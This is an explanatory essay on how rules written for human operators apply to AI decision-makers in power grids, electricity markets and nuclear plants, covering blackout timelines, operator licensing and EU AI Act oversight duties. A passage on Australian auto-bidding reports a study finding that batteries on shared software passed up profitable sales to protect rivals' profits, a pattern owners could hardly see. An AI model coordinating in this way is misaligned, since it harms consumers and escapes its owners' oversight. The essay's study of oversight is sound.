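# Governing AI that acts faster than human operators in critical infrastructure

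## AI in control rooms and the rules written for human operators

Critical infrastructure is the services whose failure quickly harms a whole society, such as electricity, water, transport, communications and payments. People run these services in real time from control rooms, cockpits and trading desks. The operator is the person at the controls, who often holds a licence or certificate, and the operating company is the firm or public body that person works for. Governments and industry bodies have written detailed rules on who may be an operator, how operators train and what they are responsible for. They wrote most of those rules when only a person, or a machine following instructions that a person had written out in full, could make an operating decision. AI systems now make a few such decisions, some before anyone could see what the system was about to do. The governance problem is whether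 the old rules still protect the public when that happens, and what could replace them where they do not.

### What a control room does

An electricity grid is a good running example because it leaves little room for error. The wires store no energy, so power stations and batteries must feed in almost exactly what customers draw out, second by second. Any mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe and Australia. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Each line can also carry only so much power before it overheats. Operators therefore watch frequency, voltage and the load on the lines, and try to keep enough margin that the sudden loss of one line or one power station does not overload the rest.

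A grid operator's job changes with the time available. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a slide deck from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (a US government energy laboratory), Kroposki divides the job into scheduling the day before, dispatch during the day (telling each power station how much to produce) and emergency operation. Kroposki says operators most need assistance in emergencies. The operator then sees alarms, works out which failure caused them, recalls a similar case, tries a remedy in a simulator and issues an instruction, such as ordering one power station to increase output and another to reduce it. This sequence comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who argued in 1993 that experienced people under time pressure rarely compare options, and instead recognise the situation and do what worked last time.

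Operators cannot always recognize a situation from experience. A flood of alarms can reach 1,000 an hour, according to Kroposki, and some events have no close precedent. In the Texas cold spell of February 2021, demand reached 69 gigawatts, compared with 57 for a typical winter peak and 67 for an extreme one.

How much a human operator can do depends on the decision time, which is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which an action still helps. An operator may have many minutes to respond to an overloaded line. A short circuit allows only a fraction of a second, so engineers long ago installed fixed-rule automation, equipment that acts by itself on rules they wrote in full beforehand. The standard example is the protective relay, which disconnects a line when the current passes a set value. Nobody approves the disconnection when it happens, but an engineer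 made the decision earlier by choosing that value, and a colleague can read the settings and work out what the relay will do at any current.

An AI decision-maker is a system with learned behaviour whose decisions take effect without a person approving each one. A neural network that forecasts tomorrow's demand does not qualify because, although it learned its behaviour from data, it only informs people. A relay acts without approval, but it does not qualify either because its behaviour is not learned.

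The term "AI" is so broad that a utility that says it uses AI could mean a weather forecast or a switch that opens by itself. Kroposki's history of AI in energy starts with the expert systems of the 1980s, which ran on if-then rules much as a relay does. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition in US law, which covers machines that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

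### What AI does in infrastructure in 2025 and 2026

Each use of AI can be classified by what happens between the system's output and the physical result. A system advises when a person reads its output and then decides what to do. It acts after approval when it prepares an action and carries it out once a person agrees. Both arrangements keep a human in the loop, meaning nothing happens until a person approves it. A system acts alone when its decisions take effect without approval. If someone watches and can intervene, that person is a human on the loop. Europe's aviation regulator sorts AI into levels along similar lines.

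Most of the AI tools that grid companies have announced are advisory. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, began a pilot in 2025 with a language model that reads requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. This work is clerical and does not involve switching lines, but staff must check each request because one wrong entry can disrupt the studies that depend on it. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe a tool that flags anomalies in new requests, identifies which parts of the grid they affect and recommends next steps from procedures and earlier cases. It retrieves and cites source documents, a common way to reduce invented answers. They write that operators "will retain final decision authority". According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management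 pilot*, the supplier spent several months in listening sessions with more than 200 grid staff before building the tool.

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has brought AI closer to live operation. Its tool GridOptions analyses congestion, which occurs when the lines cannot carry all the power on offer, and recommends remedies such as reconnecting a substation in a different pattern. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a design thesis based on observation in TenneT's control room, counts GridOptions among the first AI decision-support tools in such rooms. Koster places it in "assistance mode", in which recommendations go only from the tool to the operator. Koster also describes operators who have less and less time to look for the best remedy and settle for worse ones as a result. That time pressure is the practical case for the tool, but it is also a reason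 to expect that operators will rely on it.

AI-supported dispatch in Texas is also advisory. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, says cautiously that machine-learning systems "can assist" operators with real-time recommendations so that they decide faster in critical moments. EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, has a free demonstration tool, aLLarMa, that answers plain-English questions about alarm data. Its designers keep the operational data separate from the language model, and in 2026 they added what they call basic suggested actions. Kroposki's laboratory is working on eGridGPT, which would connect a language model to a simulated copy of the grid and test some 1,000 scenarios in half an hour before recommending anything.

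Examples of AI acting after approval are rarer, and most are prototypes. Kroposki shows a mock-up of an alarm assistant that reports falling frequency and displays a yes-or-no prompt to redispatch generation. EPRI's study assistant, Raphson, drafts a scope of work and, once an engineer approves it, sets a group of AI agents to run the simulations. This hands real work to the agents, although they change a model of the grid rather than the grid itself.

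The clearest case of AI acting alone is in the electricity market. In Australia's National Electricity Market, which serves the eastern and southern states, owners of power stations and batteries submit bids that state how much power they offer at which prices. The market operator uses the bids to decide who generates in each five-minute interval. Owners can replace their bids, or rebid, until shortly before dispatch. Battery owners have good reason to rebid constantly, since energy sold now cannot be sold an hour later at a better price. Modo Energy (2025), an industry analyst, counted 5,000 energy bids a day across the market in 2021 and 30,000 a day in 2025, when there was roughly one bid every three seconds.

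The Australian Energy Regulator reports in its *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) that auto-bidding accounts for "the vast majority of rebids" by batteries and renewable generators and works "with little or no human intervention". These bids have physical effects, because a battery charges or discharges according to which of its bids the market accepts.

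It is less clear whether these systems count as AI decision-makers. The AER defines auto-bidding as an algorithm with a pre-defined set of instructions or rules, which sounds like fixed-rule automation. But Tesla (2026), whose Autobidder is one of the two largest products, told the regulator that it wanted to demonstrate how AI "is integrated into auto-bidding software". Outsiders can't easily tell how much of any one bid comes from learned components. At least some of the software seems to qualify as an AI decision-maker, but the rebid count doesn't measure how many decisions those components make.

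The suppliers dispute that the machines act alone. Tesla says people set the price thresholds, the battery's minimum and maximum charge, and the order of priorities, so the software stays "firmly under human control". The *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) from its competitor Fluence calls bidding systems tools for carrying out a trading strategy that the market participant has chosen, and notes that human traders often trigger a rebid by changing the settings. Both companies were arguing against a proposal to label automated rebids, so they had an interest in describing the software as a mere instrument. They are still right that a person chooses the strategy, although the software then chooses the bid.

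*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) gives a reason to think it matters who chooses each bid, even when a person chose the strategy. Tesla's and Fluence's systems run two-thirds of the Australian battery capacity whose software supplier is known, so many competing owners use the same product. Eschenbaum estimated the value of stored energy to each battery at each moment, then simulated lowering the price of capacity that the battery had priced out of the market until it would sell, and recalculated the market result. An owner seeking only its own profit should already have lowered the price wherever that was profitable. In the evening peak, batteries passed up these profitable sales when selling would have cut the profits of other firms' batteries running the same software.

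The size of the effect depends on λ, the weight given in a battery's bids to the profits of rival-owned batteries on the same software. A λ of 0 means no weight, and a λ of 1 means the same weight as the owner's profits. Eschenbaum's estimate is close to 1, but only where one supplier's software controls more than about 30% of the battery capacity priced near the market price. To check the result, he built 500 comparison groups from batteries on different software, and none explained the bids as well. He estimates that the effect costs consumers about $5.5 million a year.

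That is a small sum for a national market, and it comes from one study that holds every other bid fixed. The test also cannot reveal intent, because it measures only behaviour. Tesla maintains that its system cannot coordinate with others without explicit human input. The finding is relevant here because it does not require anyone to have given such input. If Eschenbaum is right, the bids followed a pattern that may have arisen without any owner choosing it, and an owner reviewing one battery's bids would have had trouble seeing it. He thinks owners rarely override the software anyway, because the calculation is complex and bidding is fast.

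Google took the same step earlier with data centre cooling. In 2018 it announced that a machine-learning system was directly adjusting the cooling at several of its data centres under staff supervision. An earlier version had only recommended settings to staff.

Nearly all AI in the control rooms of large grid companies is still advisory. PJM runs a large grid in the eastern United States, and its chief strategy officer wrote in October 2026, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). PJM's working example is a tool that helps staff review applications from new power stations. Record-keeping is one obstacle to giving AI more control. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that few utilities could trace afterwards which information an AI system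 had used, what it had done and why. An operating company that cannot trace this would struggle to explain a blackout to its regulator.

Similar assurances from the big companies are weaker evidence than they look, for two reasons. First, Stewart and colleagues point out that smaller utilities tend to buy products with AI already inside, have little power to make suppliers change them, and face lighter regulation. Second, the plans favour automation when there is least time to act. Kroposki's list of functions for the future control room includes "Automation especially in emergency condition".

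### Rules that presuppose a person

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) certifies the people who run North America's high-voltage grid. It also writes the grid's standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes binding in the United States. The certification standard, PER-003-2 (*Operating Personnel Credentials*), applies to organisations that oversee reliability across a wide area, balance supply and demand, or run transmission lines. Each must staff its real-time operating positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate, and must keep lists of positions, names, certificate numbers and shifts as evidence. For the wide-area role, the certificate covers eight fields of competence, including emergency operations, voltage control and the protection equipment described above. Any failure to staff a position with a certified operator counts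 as a "severe" violation.

A footnote allows people without a certificate to do reliability work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed at that position, who "has ultimate responsibility for the performance of the reliability-related tasks". The footnote refers to "personnel", which on a plain reading does not include software. The standard requires a certified operator to be present but does not require that operator to make any particular decision. An operating company could therefore staff every position with certified operators, hand more and more decisions to software, and still comply fully.

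Training rules also assume a human operator. In 2010 FERC approved standards that require grid companies to train their system operators, verify that each one can perform the assigned tasks, and give each one emergency training. The standards include no equivalent test for a machine-learning system that recommends how to restore a dead line or restores it itself.

For decades, US nuclear regulations (10 CFR 50.54) have barred a plant's owner from letting anyone except a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate the reactor's controls, with a narrow exception for trainees and the like. Each licence belongs to a named individual, who must pass an examination to get it. Reactors also shut down automatically when measurements cross set limits. This is not generally seen as conflicting with the licensing rule, because the shutdown equipment follows fixed rules that engineers specified and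 regulators reviewed in advance.

Under 14 CFR 91.3, the US rule on the pilot in command, the pilot is directly responsible for the aircraft and is the "final authority" on its operation. The rule also lets the pilot depart from other flight rules as far as an emergency requires. This permission makes sense only for someone who can judge that an emergency exists and answer for that judgment afterwards.

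None of these provisions mentions AI, and the power sector has few other rules that cover it. Stewart and colleagues found "no widespread regulation for use of AI in the electric sector" in September 2025, and they expected standards to fall behind adoption. They suggested that high-consequence actions, such as autonomous protection of equipment, may need a conventional fallback and a manual mode. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, regulates AI systems directly and includes human oversight among its requirements.

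The Australian Energy Regulator (AER, 2026) asked the industry in March for its views on AI in bidding. Its August bulletin leaves existing obligations unchanged, so a market participant is still responsible if its software breaks the rules. The AER treats sending automated bids straight to the market operator, with no ability to verify or adjust them, as higher risk. It does not forbid the practice, and the bulletin has no legal force. The company therefore remains answerable for its bids, but review by a competent person becomes optional. Who should pay when an automated bid goes wrong is a separate question of liability.

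### The argument

The worry behind all this can be set out in four premises.

1. The rules give operating decisions to a competent, accountable person.
2. Some AI systems act before a person can review what they do.
3. No person then makes those decisions.
4. The protection that the rules offer depends on a person deciding.

Therefore the protection lapses for those decisions, even where the operating company complies with every rule.

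The first premise accurately describes the rules' purpose, though PER-003 shows that their wording can fail to achieve it. The second premise needs qualifying. Five minutes is long enough for a trader to glance at one bid, and Tesla itself describes traders manually overriding a few of the software's suggestions. It would be more accurate to say that in practice nobody reviews most Australian rebids, because of their number, their complexity and the hour of the night. The premise would be strictly true of a system that had to respond to a fault within a second, but the grid projects described above have not reached that point.

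Tesla and Fluence would reject the third premise. In their view, the person who set the software's strategy and limits has made the decision, just as the engineer who set a relay has. If they are right, the argument fails, and the software should worry us no more than relays do. But the comparison holds only to the extent that someone can know in advance what the software will do within its limits, as they can with a relay. Tesla told the AER that certifying each release of bidding software would mean modelling all outcomes across market scenarios, which it called computationally unfeasible. This is a fair objection to compulsory certification, but it also implies that the software differs from a relay, since nobody can decide in advance on outcomes that nobody can work out in advance. Setting limits is still a real decision, and a tight enough limit may be all the protection a service needs,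 but it only bounds the worst case, and the software still determines what happens within the limit.

The fourth premise describes the gap that is easiest to repair. Other measures might serve the same purpose as certification and licensing, such as limits that the software cannot cross, automatic halts, tests before deployment, or a duty on the company that does not depend on any one person's judgement. The conclusion concerns the loss of only one safeguard. A service could lose that safeguard and still become safer if the software made fewer mistakes than a tired operator with 1,000 alarms an hour, but the existing rules would give the public no way of knowing that it had. Whether institutions can repair the gap in time depends first on how much time the decisions allow.

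## How much time a decision allows and how much a person needs

A person can make an operating decision only if four steps fit into the decision time: detecting the problem, diagnosing it, choosing a response and carrying it out while it can still help. Written as a sum, the test is

detection + diagnosis + choice + execution ≤ decision time.

If even the best operator needs more time than the decision allows, the designer must hand the decision to a machine or change the installation so that it gives the operator enough time.

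Nuclear regulators apply this test most formally. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, marks a series of moments in an accident. At T0 the plant needs a safety system, at T1 the operators receive the alarm, and at Tc they finish their response. T3 is the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state, one it can remain in without causing harm. The plant reaches that state at T4. The decision time is T3 minus T1, and the operators succeed if Tc comes before T3. Engineers calculate T3 by modelling the fault, and they estimate Tc by analysing the task or watching crews perform it.

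Pumps and valves need time to work, so the last useful moment to act (T3) comes well before the damage (T4). A late alarm also lengthens the gap between T0 and T1, using up time before the operators know they need it.

### Deadlines from milliseconds to days

The table below gives times from electricity grids and nuclear plants. The shortest come from the Spanish government's June 2025 report on that year's blackout. The deadlines for replacing a failed power station come from NERC's *BAL-002-2* (2015), and the 30-minute limit for grids appears in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The longest comes from *Handreiking VOBK* (2025), a draft guideline from ANVS, the Dutch nuclear regulator. Investigators measured some of these times, while regulators chose others as deadlines or as minimum times for designers to allow.

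| Event | Time | Kind of figure | Who or what acts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One end of a power link disconnects after a signal from the other end | 0.23 seconds | Measured in 2025 | Protective relay | Spanish government |
| Falling frequency passes all six thresholds for disconnecting customers | 1.44 seconds | Measured in 2025 | Automatic load shedding | Spanish government |
| Supply and demand return to balance after a large power station fails | 15 minutes | Deadline | Automatic controls, then operators | NERC |
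| The grid returns to secure operation after a failure | 30 minutes | Deadline in 2003 | Operators | U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force |
| Reactor accident, action from the control room | 30 minutes | Minimum before the design may rely on people | Automatic safety systems, then operators | ONR |
| Reactor accident, action elsewhere in the plant | 60 minutes | Example of a minimum in international guidance | Plant staff | ONR |
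| A warm power station starts up to help control voltage | 90 minutes | Owner's estimate in 2025 | Operators and plant staff | Spanish government |
| Grid reserves return to normal after the 15-minute recovery | 90 minutes | Deadline | Operators | NERC |
| A nuclear site manages without outside supplies | 72 hours | Proposed minimum | Plant staff | ANVS |

Load shedding is the automatic disconnection of some customers when the grid's frequency falls, so that the remaining power stations can supply everyone else. In Spain, the equipment first disconnects pumps at hydroelectric stations, at 49.5 cycles a second, then blocks of customers at 49.0 and at every further drop of 0.2, down to 48.0. In the 2025 blackout, the frequency crossed successive thresholds between 0.16 and 0.44 seconds apart. No one could have read the frequency and chosen a block of customers in that time, so engineers had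 made the choice years earlier.

When a large power station fails, automatic controls slow the fall in frequency within seconds. Operators then have the rest of a 15-minute period to bring in reserves. Policy as well as physics determines the length of that period. According to NERC's *Disturbance Control Performance* (2015), the rules before 1996 required recovery to begin within one minute and finish within ten. FERC approved the newer standard but told NERC to address its concerns about extensions of the 15-minute period.

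Engineers have long used such times to decide what must be automatic. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the American nuclear standard ANS-58.8 gives minimum response times for operators, which designers use to establish whether a person may perform a safety action or it must be automatic. A change to the plant that gives operators more time can therefore remove the need for an automatic device.

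### The nuclear grace period

In many countries, reactor designers must assume that operators take no useful action for a set time after an accident begins. Engineers call this the grace period, and it often lasts 30 minutes. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a plant to stay safe without human intervention for about half an hour after its safety system starts. The safety equipment must therefore start automatically and have enough capacity, such as cooling water, to keep the plant safe until people take over.

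ONR's rule is stricter than simply adding up the time operators need. Suppose operators need 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and 5 minutes to open a valve, and the valve must open within 25 minutes of the alarm. The operators would finish in 17 minutes, 8 minutes before the deadline. The design still fails under ONR's rule, because the designer may not count on any operator action before minute 30, which means the valve would open at minute 35. The designer has to automate the valve or enlarge the water supply so that the valve can open later.

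ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic study of how long operators need. Any such estimate would vary with the accident and the plant. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The grace period keeps the plant from depending on operators during that time. During this period, they may still start a safety system early or restore one that has failed, but they must not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly.

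ONR counts the 30 minutes from the alarm, whereas the association of western European nuclear regulators (WENRA) and the Dutch draft count from the event that caused the accident. If the alarm came five minutes after that event, operators would have 25 minutes under WENRA's method and 30 under ONR's. ONR accepts that a crane driver may need much less than half an hour, since the driver is already controlling the load and the right response is always to stop. Owners of existing plants may also argue for earlier action case by case, and the rule does not cover severe accidents beyond those the plant was designed for.

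The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, took a less rigid approach than the European rules, which require plants to give operators enough time to act. It considered whether it needed new criteria for operators' safety actions and closed the issue without new requirements. Its staff judged that better training, plant-specific simulators, improved emergency procedures and a safety examination of every plant had dealt with the concern. In effect, the NRC relied on operators becoming faster and more reliable.

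The grace period means decision time is partly a design choice. On a grid, spare capacity in the lines and power stations serves much the same purpose as a large water tank. Two blackouts show how much time that margin can provide and how operators can lose it.

### North America, 14 August 2003

The August 2003 blackout affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in the United States and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began in the northern Ohio network of the utility FirstEnergy.

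At 2:14 p.m. the software that raised alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working. The operators did not know this, and they took the lack of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong. At 3:05 a high-voltage line sagged into a tree and disconnected, although it was carrying less than half its rated load. Its power moved to other lines, and two more disconnected at 3:32 and 3:41. Staff at neighbouring companies telephoned about the trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw nothing on their screens to confirm it. At about 3:42 an operator told the computer staff that the system was not working properly.

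A fourth major line disconnected at 4:06, and overloads then spread from line to line. Most of the collapse happened between 4:10 and 4:13, as relays disconnected lines and power stations across the region. Each relay was protecting its own equipment, and no operator could have kept up with them.

The operators had an hour between the first of these failures and the fourth. The rules gave them 30 minutes to return the grid to a secure state, in which it could survive one more failure. They did not do so, which NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) lists as a violation. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that disconnecting customers using about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have stopped the blackout from spreading. Operators can order this drastic step within minutes.

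Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) summarises the official causes as operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, which grids need to hold their voltage. The operators made errors, but most of their hour had passed before they knew they had a decision to make. They failed at detection, the first of the four steps. Working alarms would have helped them more than a faster decision-maker, and an AI system that relied on the same faulty data might have done no better.

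### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Spanish operators knew something was wrong and responded promptly. Their problem was voltage, which grid companies control through reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Shunt reactors, which are large coils, lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, and the Spanish operators connected and disconnected them manually.

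The Spanish government's report and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, together give this sequence:

- **12:03–12:08.** Frequency and voltage swing up and down for almost five minutes. At 12:04 the operators telephone the French grid company to reduce exports. They reconnect five lines to steady the grid and disconnect four shunt reactors because the voltage has dipped.
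- **12:16–12:25.** The swings return, and a second, larger episode begins at 12:19. The operators reduce exports again, reconnect two more lines and disconnect four more shunt reactors.
- **12:26–12:28.** Voltage is rising, so the operators connect five shunt reactors. They also call for a power station that can regulate voltage. The quickest one available needs 90 minutes, even though it is still warm from running that morning.
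- **12:32:00.** After a brief fall, voltage starts to rise across the grid.
- **12:32:57.** A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage on its generation side, and the grid loses 355 megawatts of wind and solar power.
- **12:33:16–12:33:18.** Another 1,655 megawatts disconnect, mostly solar and wind power in the south-west.
- **12:33:19–12:33:22.** Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Load shedding disconnects customers but fails to stop the collapse.
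- **12:33:24.** The last link to France stops carrying power.

Between 12:04 and 12:28, the operators carried out 20 switching operations and made their telephone calls to France and Portugal. The swings died down. According to ENTSO-E, the same measures also raised the voltage, but it stayed within the permitted range. Five of the eight shunt reactors the operators had disconnected were still off when the final voltage rise began.

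Operators then had about 78 seconds before the loss of generation made the collapse probably unavoidable. Their chances were worse than that figure suggests, because the first sign was ambiguous. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) gives the voltage on the grid side of the Granada transformer as 417.9 kilovolts when it disconnected, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. An operator waiting for the grid to exceed a limit would have seen power stations start to disconnect first. The next major loss of generation came 19 seconds after the transformer disconnected.

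About 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. ENTSO-E found that operators could not connect the rest in time because manual switching took too long. A few minutes earlier, they had taken about two minutes to connect five reactors. De Simón Martín, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of León, also judges that people cannot decide and act quickly enough for such fast events.

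The final report of the panel under Kaschnitz and Balog (2026) records voltage more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds in Spain. The official scale for grid incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the high voltage that caused Spain's blackout did not formally count as one.

The grid company disputes how much the manual switching mattered. Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that its shunt reactors worked correctly, but that such static devices cannot replace the continuous voltage control that power stations must provide. ENTSO-E's findings partly support this. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and most renewable plants kept a fixed ratio between useful and reactive power, as Spanish rules then required. When these plants reduced output, they also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose further. Automatic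 equipment should therefore have done most of the voltage control during those 78 seconds. The operators' manual switching was a backup, too slow to make up for the missing automatic response.

Operators had hours to make earlier decisions. On the evening before the blackout, a power station in Andalusia that was due to help control voltage became unavailable. Another replaced it overnight, but in the morning Red Eléctrica concluded that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. Red Eléctrica (2026) points out that the final report does not list its scheduling among the causes. Still, by 12:26 it was too late to bring another power station online, but a person could have ordered one that morning without rushing.

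The operators would also have needed better information. According to pv magazine, they had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what power stations supplied. FirstEnergy's operators had lacked alarms. In both blackouts, people had a long time to act but could not clearly see the danger approaching.

According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel's recommendations on voltage control address both speed and visibility. Grid companies should control shunt reactors automatically and display their reactive power reserves in real time. Renewable plants should adjust reactive power in response to voltage wherever possible. Spain should keep its main grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts, as other countries do, because operating at up to 435 leaves almost no room before equipment disconnects. Some of this work has begun. Red Eléctrica (2026) reports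 that a new voltage-control service is running.

Automatic load shedding worked as designed that day but could not save the grid, because it was designed for a shortage of generation and falling frequency. The panel recommends that emergency plans also cover fast changes in voltage. Heavier spinning machinery would not have provided the missing time either. It gives a grid inertia, which slows changes in frequency, but the panel's simulations indicate that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with Europe anyway. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) also rejects a lack of inertia as the cause.

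### Does speed exclude people?

These cases support a narrower claim than the argument's second premise, which was that some AI systems act before a person can review what they do. Even before AI, no person was making decisions in real time when they allowed less than a second, as with relays and load shedding. If a learned system replaced a relay, the public would lose a setting that others could check in advance, which is a real loss but different from losing an operator.

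Many other infrastructure decisions allow minutes or hours. Operators choose a day ahead which power stations will run, and they have 15 minutes to recover from the loss of a large one. If an AI system makes such decisions without approval, it is because the operating company has decided that review is not worth the cost or delay, not because the system is too fast. A regulator could require the company to review them. Whether a reviewer would examine each decision properly depends on how many there are to check.

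Voltage control in Spain lies between these cases. Manual switching was adequate on most days but far too slow on 28 April. The panel's remedy is to automate the task, which does not require AI. A controller could connect a shunt reactor whenever voltage stays above a set value, and an engineer could read that rule as easily as a relay's settings. A short decision time is a reason for automation, but using a system with learned behaviour needs a further reason, such as a problem too complex for fixed rules.

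The premise has a better defence, which is that AI could shorten the time available. Decision time depends roughly on two quantities:

decision time ≈ distance to the limit ÷ speed of approach.

In the 57 seconds after 12:32:00, voltage at the Olmedilla substation rose from 413 to 428 kilovolts, or about 0.26 kilovolts a second. At that rate, it would have taken about 84 seconds to rise from 413 kilovolts to Spain's upper limit of 435. At twice that rate, it would have taken about 42 seconds. Anything that makes many devices adjust at once therefore leaves operators less time to respond, even if each device behaves sensibly.

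Something similar happened in Spain without AI. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, the output of large renewable plants fell by about 500 megawatts, and voltage rose as they absorbed less reactive power. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) relays the panel's warning about such rapid changes, which can occur when solar plants cut output after prices turn negative. Each owner has good reason to stop selling at a loss. But if thousands of AI systems learned to respond to the same price within a second, the grid would have to absorb all their responses at once. Some systems might then react to the disturbance the others had caused and make it grow even faster.

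Competition could also shorten the commercially tolerable time for human review without changing the physical decision time. A battery owner whose trader approves every bid works from older prices than a rival whose software rebids automatically, and may lose money as a result. This gives the owner a reason to drop the approval step, even though the market still sets dispatch only every five minutes.

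There is little evidence so far that AI has shortened decision times on a grid. The panel did not list AI among the causes of the Iberian blackout, and the growth in Australian rebids shows that bidding is more frequent, not that supply is less stable. AI could still plausibly shorten decision times, and ordinary control equipment has already had a similar effect.

Regulators can also lengthen decision time. The panel recommends smoothing rapid changes in plants' output, which would slow the approach to the limit. The narrower voltage range would increase the distance to it. Some financial exchanges deliberately slow trading for a related reason. Constraints like these apply equally whether a person or an AI system controls a plant, so a regulator can set them without determining how much of the software is learned. But the panel's recommendations are voluntary, and an owner who profits from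 reacting quickly has little reason to slow down before a rule requires it.

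## Human oversight as a legal duty and as a working practice

Lawmakers who worry about AI in critical infrastructure have mostly proposed putting a person in charge of it, but they disagree about what that person must do. A California bill would have required someone to approve every action in advance. European law will require someone who understands the system and can stop it, and Montana requires a written policy. The choice matters most for very fast systems, because a person can switch off a system that acts in a tenth of a second but cannot approve its actions in advance. Slower systems leave time for a check, but decades of research suggest that people are poor at checking machines that are usually right.

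### In the loop, on the loop and in command

A person can oversee a system by approving each action (in the loop), by watching and being able to intervene (on the loop), or by being in command. A human in command sets the system's goals and limits and decides when it must refer a decision to a person, but takes no part in individual actions. In Tesla's and Fluence's accounts of their bidding software, the battery owner has this role.

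Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match these arrangements to infrastructure tasks. They want a human in the loop for restoring service after a failure and for reconfiguring the network, because a mistake could do great harm. They consider a human on the loop enough for steady running and for predicting which equipment needs maintenance. They assign crises such as cyberattacks and very large failures to a human in command, because the choices are partly political and ethical. They accept full automation for balancing load within milliseconds and for stopping electrical failures from spreading, where people are "physically too slow to act", provided that engineers have made the system safe by design, with preset limits and a fallback.

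Sharma and Pursiainen expect a service to switch between these arrangements or use several at once. A controller that reacts in milliseconds has no human in the loop, but it can still have a human in command who set its limits months earlier.

Their case for full automation conflicts with their warning that AI copes badly with cascading failures, which go beyond what the system learned from its data. Preventing such cascades is one of their examples of a task to automate fully. Human slowness alone doesn't justify using a learned system, so their case depends heavily on the safety condition. For this condition, they cite guidance from ISO, the international standards body, which includes placing conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls.

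### What European law requires of the overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. It divides those duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it and in this field is usually the operating company. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the list of what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

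- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

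The overseer must have these abilities but may never need to use most of them. The list does not require anyone to approve an action before it happens. The Act does require approval for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The legislators wrote no similar rule for power grids.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The oversight requirement is looser than the North American rule for grid operators, which requires a certificate and a staffed position. Article 26 does not require an examination or limit how many systems one person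 may oversee.

### Which infrastructure systems the duty covers

An infrastructure AI system is high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, redefined a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or one whose failure would endanger them. A system used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, optimisation, automation or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

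The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published two months before that amendment, take a narrower view, based on whether the system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. On that test, an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a system that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic are safety components, but a system that forecasts electricity demand is not.

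The examples from grid control rooms are harder to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown, but not if it warns the control room of an impending outage, because the warning is one precaution among several and an operator decides what to do. A company selling an anomaly detector could reasonably read these examples either way. The draft also excludes systems that forecast imbalances between supply and demand. The Commission concedes that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability, but it finds no direct link to harm.

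The draft also covers a system only if a member state has formally identified the company using it as critical, and it excludes safety components for nuclear energy production. Bidding software like that used in Australia would probably be excluded too, since its purpose is to earn money from a battery. It is less clear whether TenneT's GridOptions counts as a safety component. If it does, the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks would not apply, because the Commission regards a specific recommendation as playing a decisive role in the decision.

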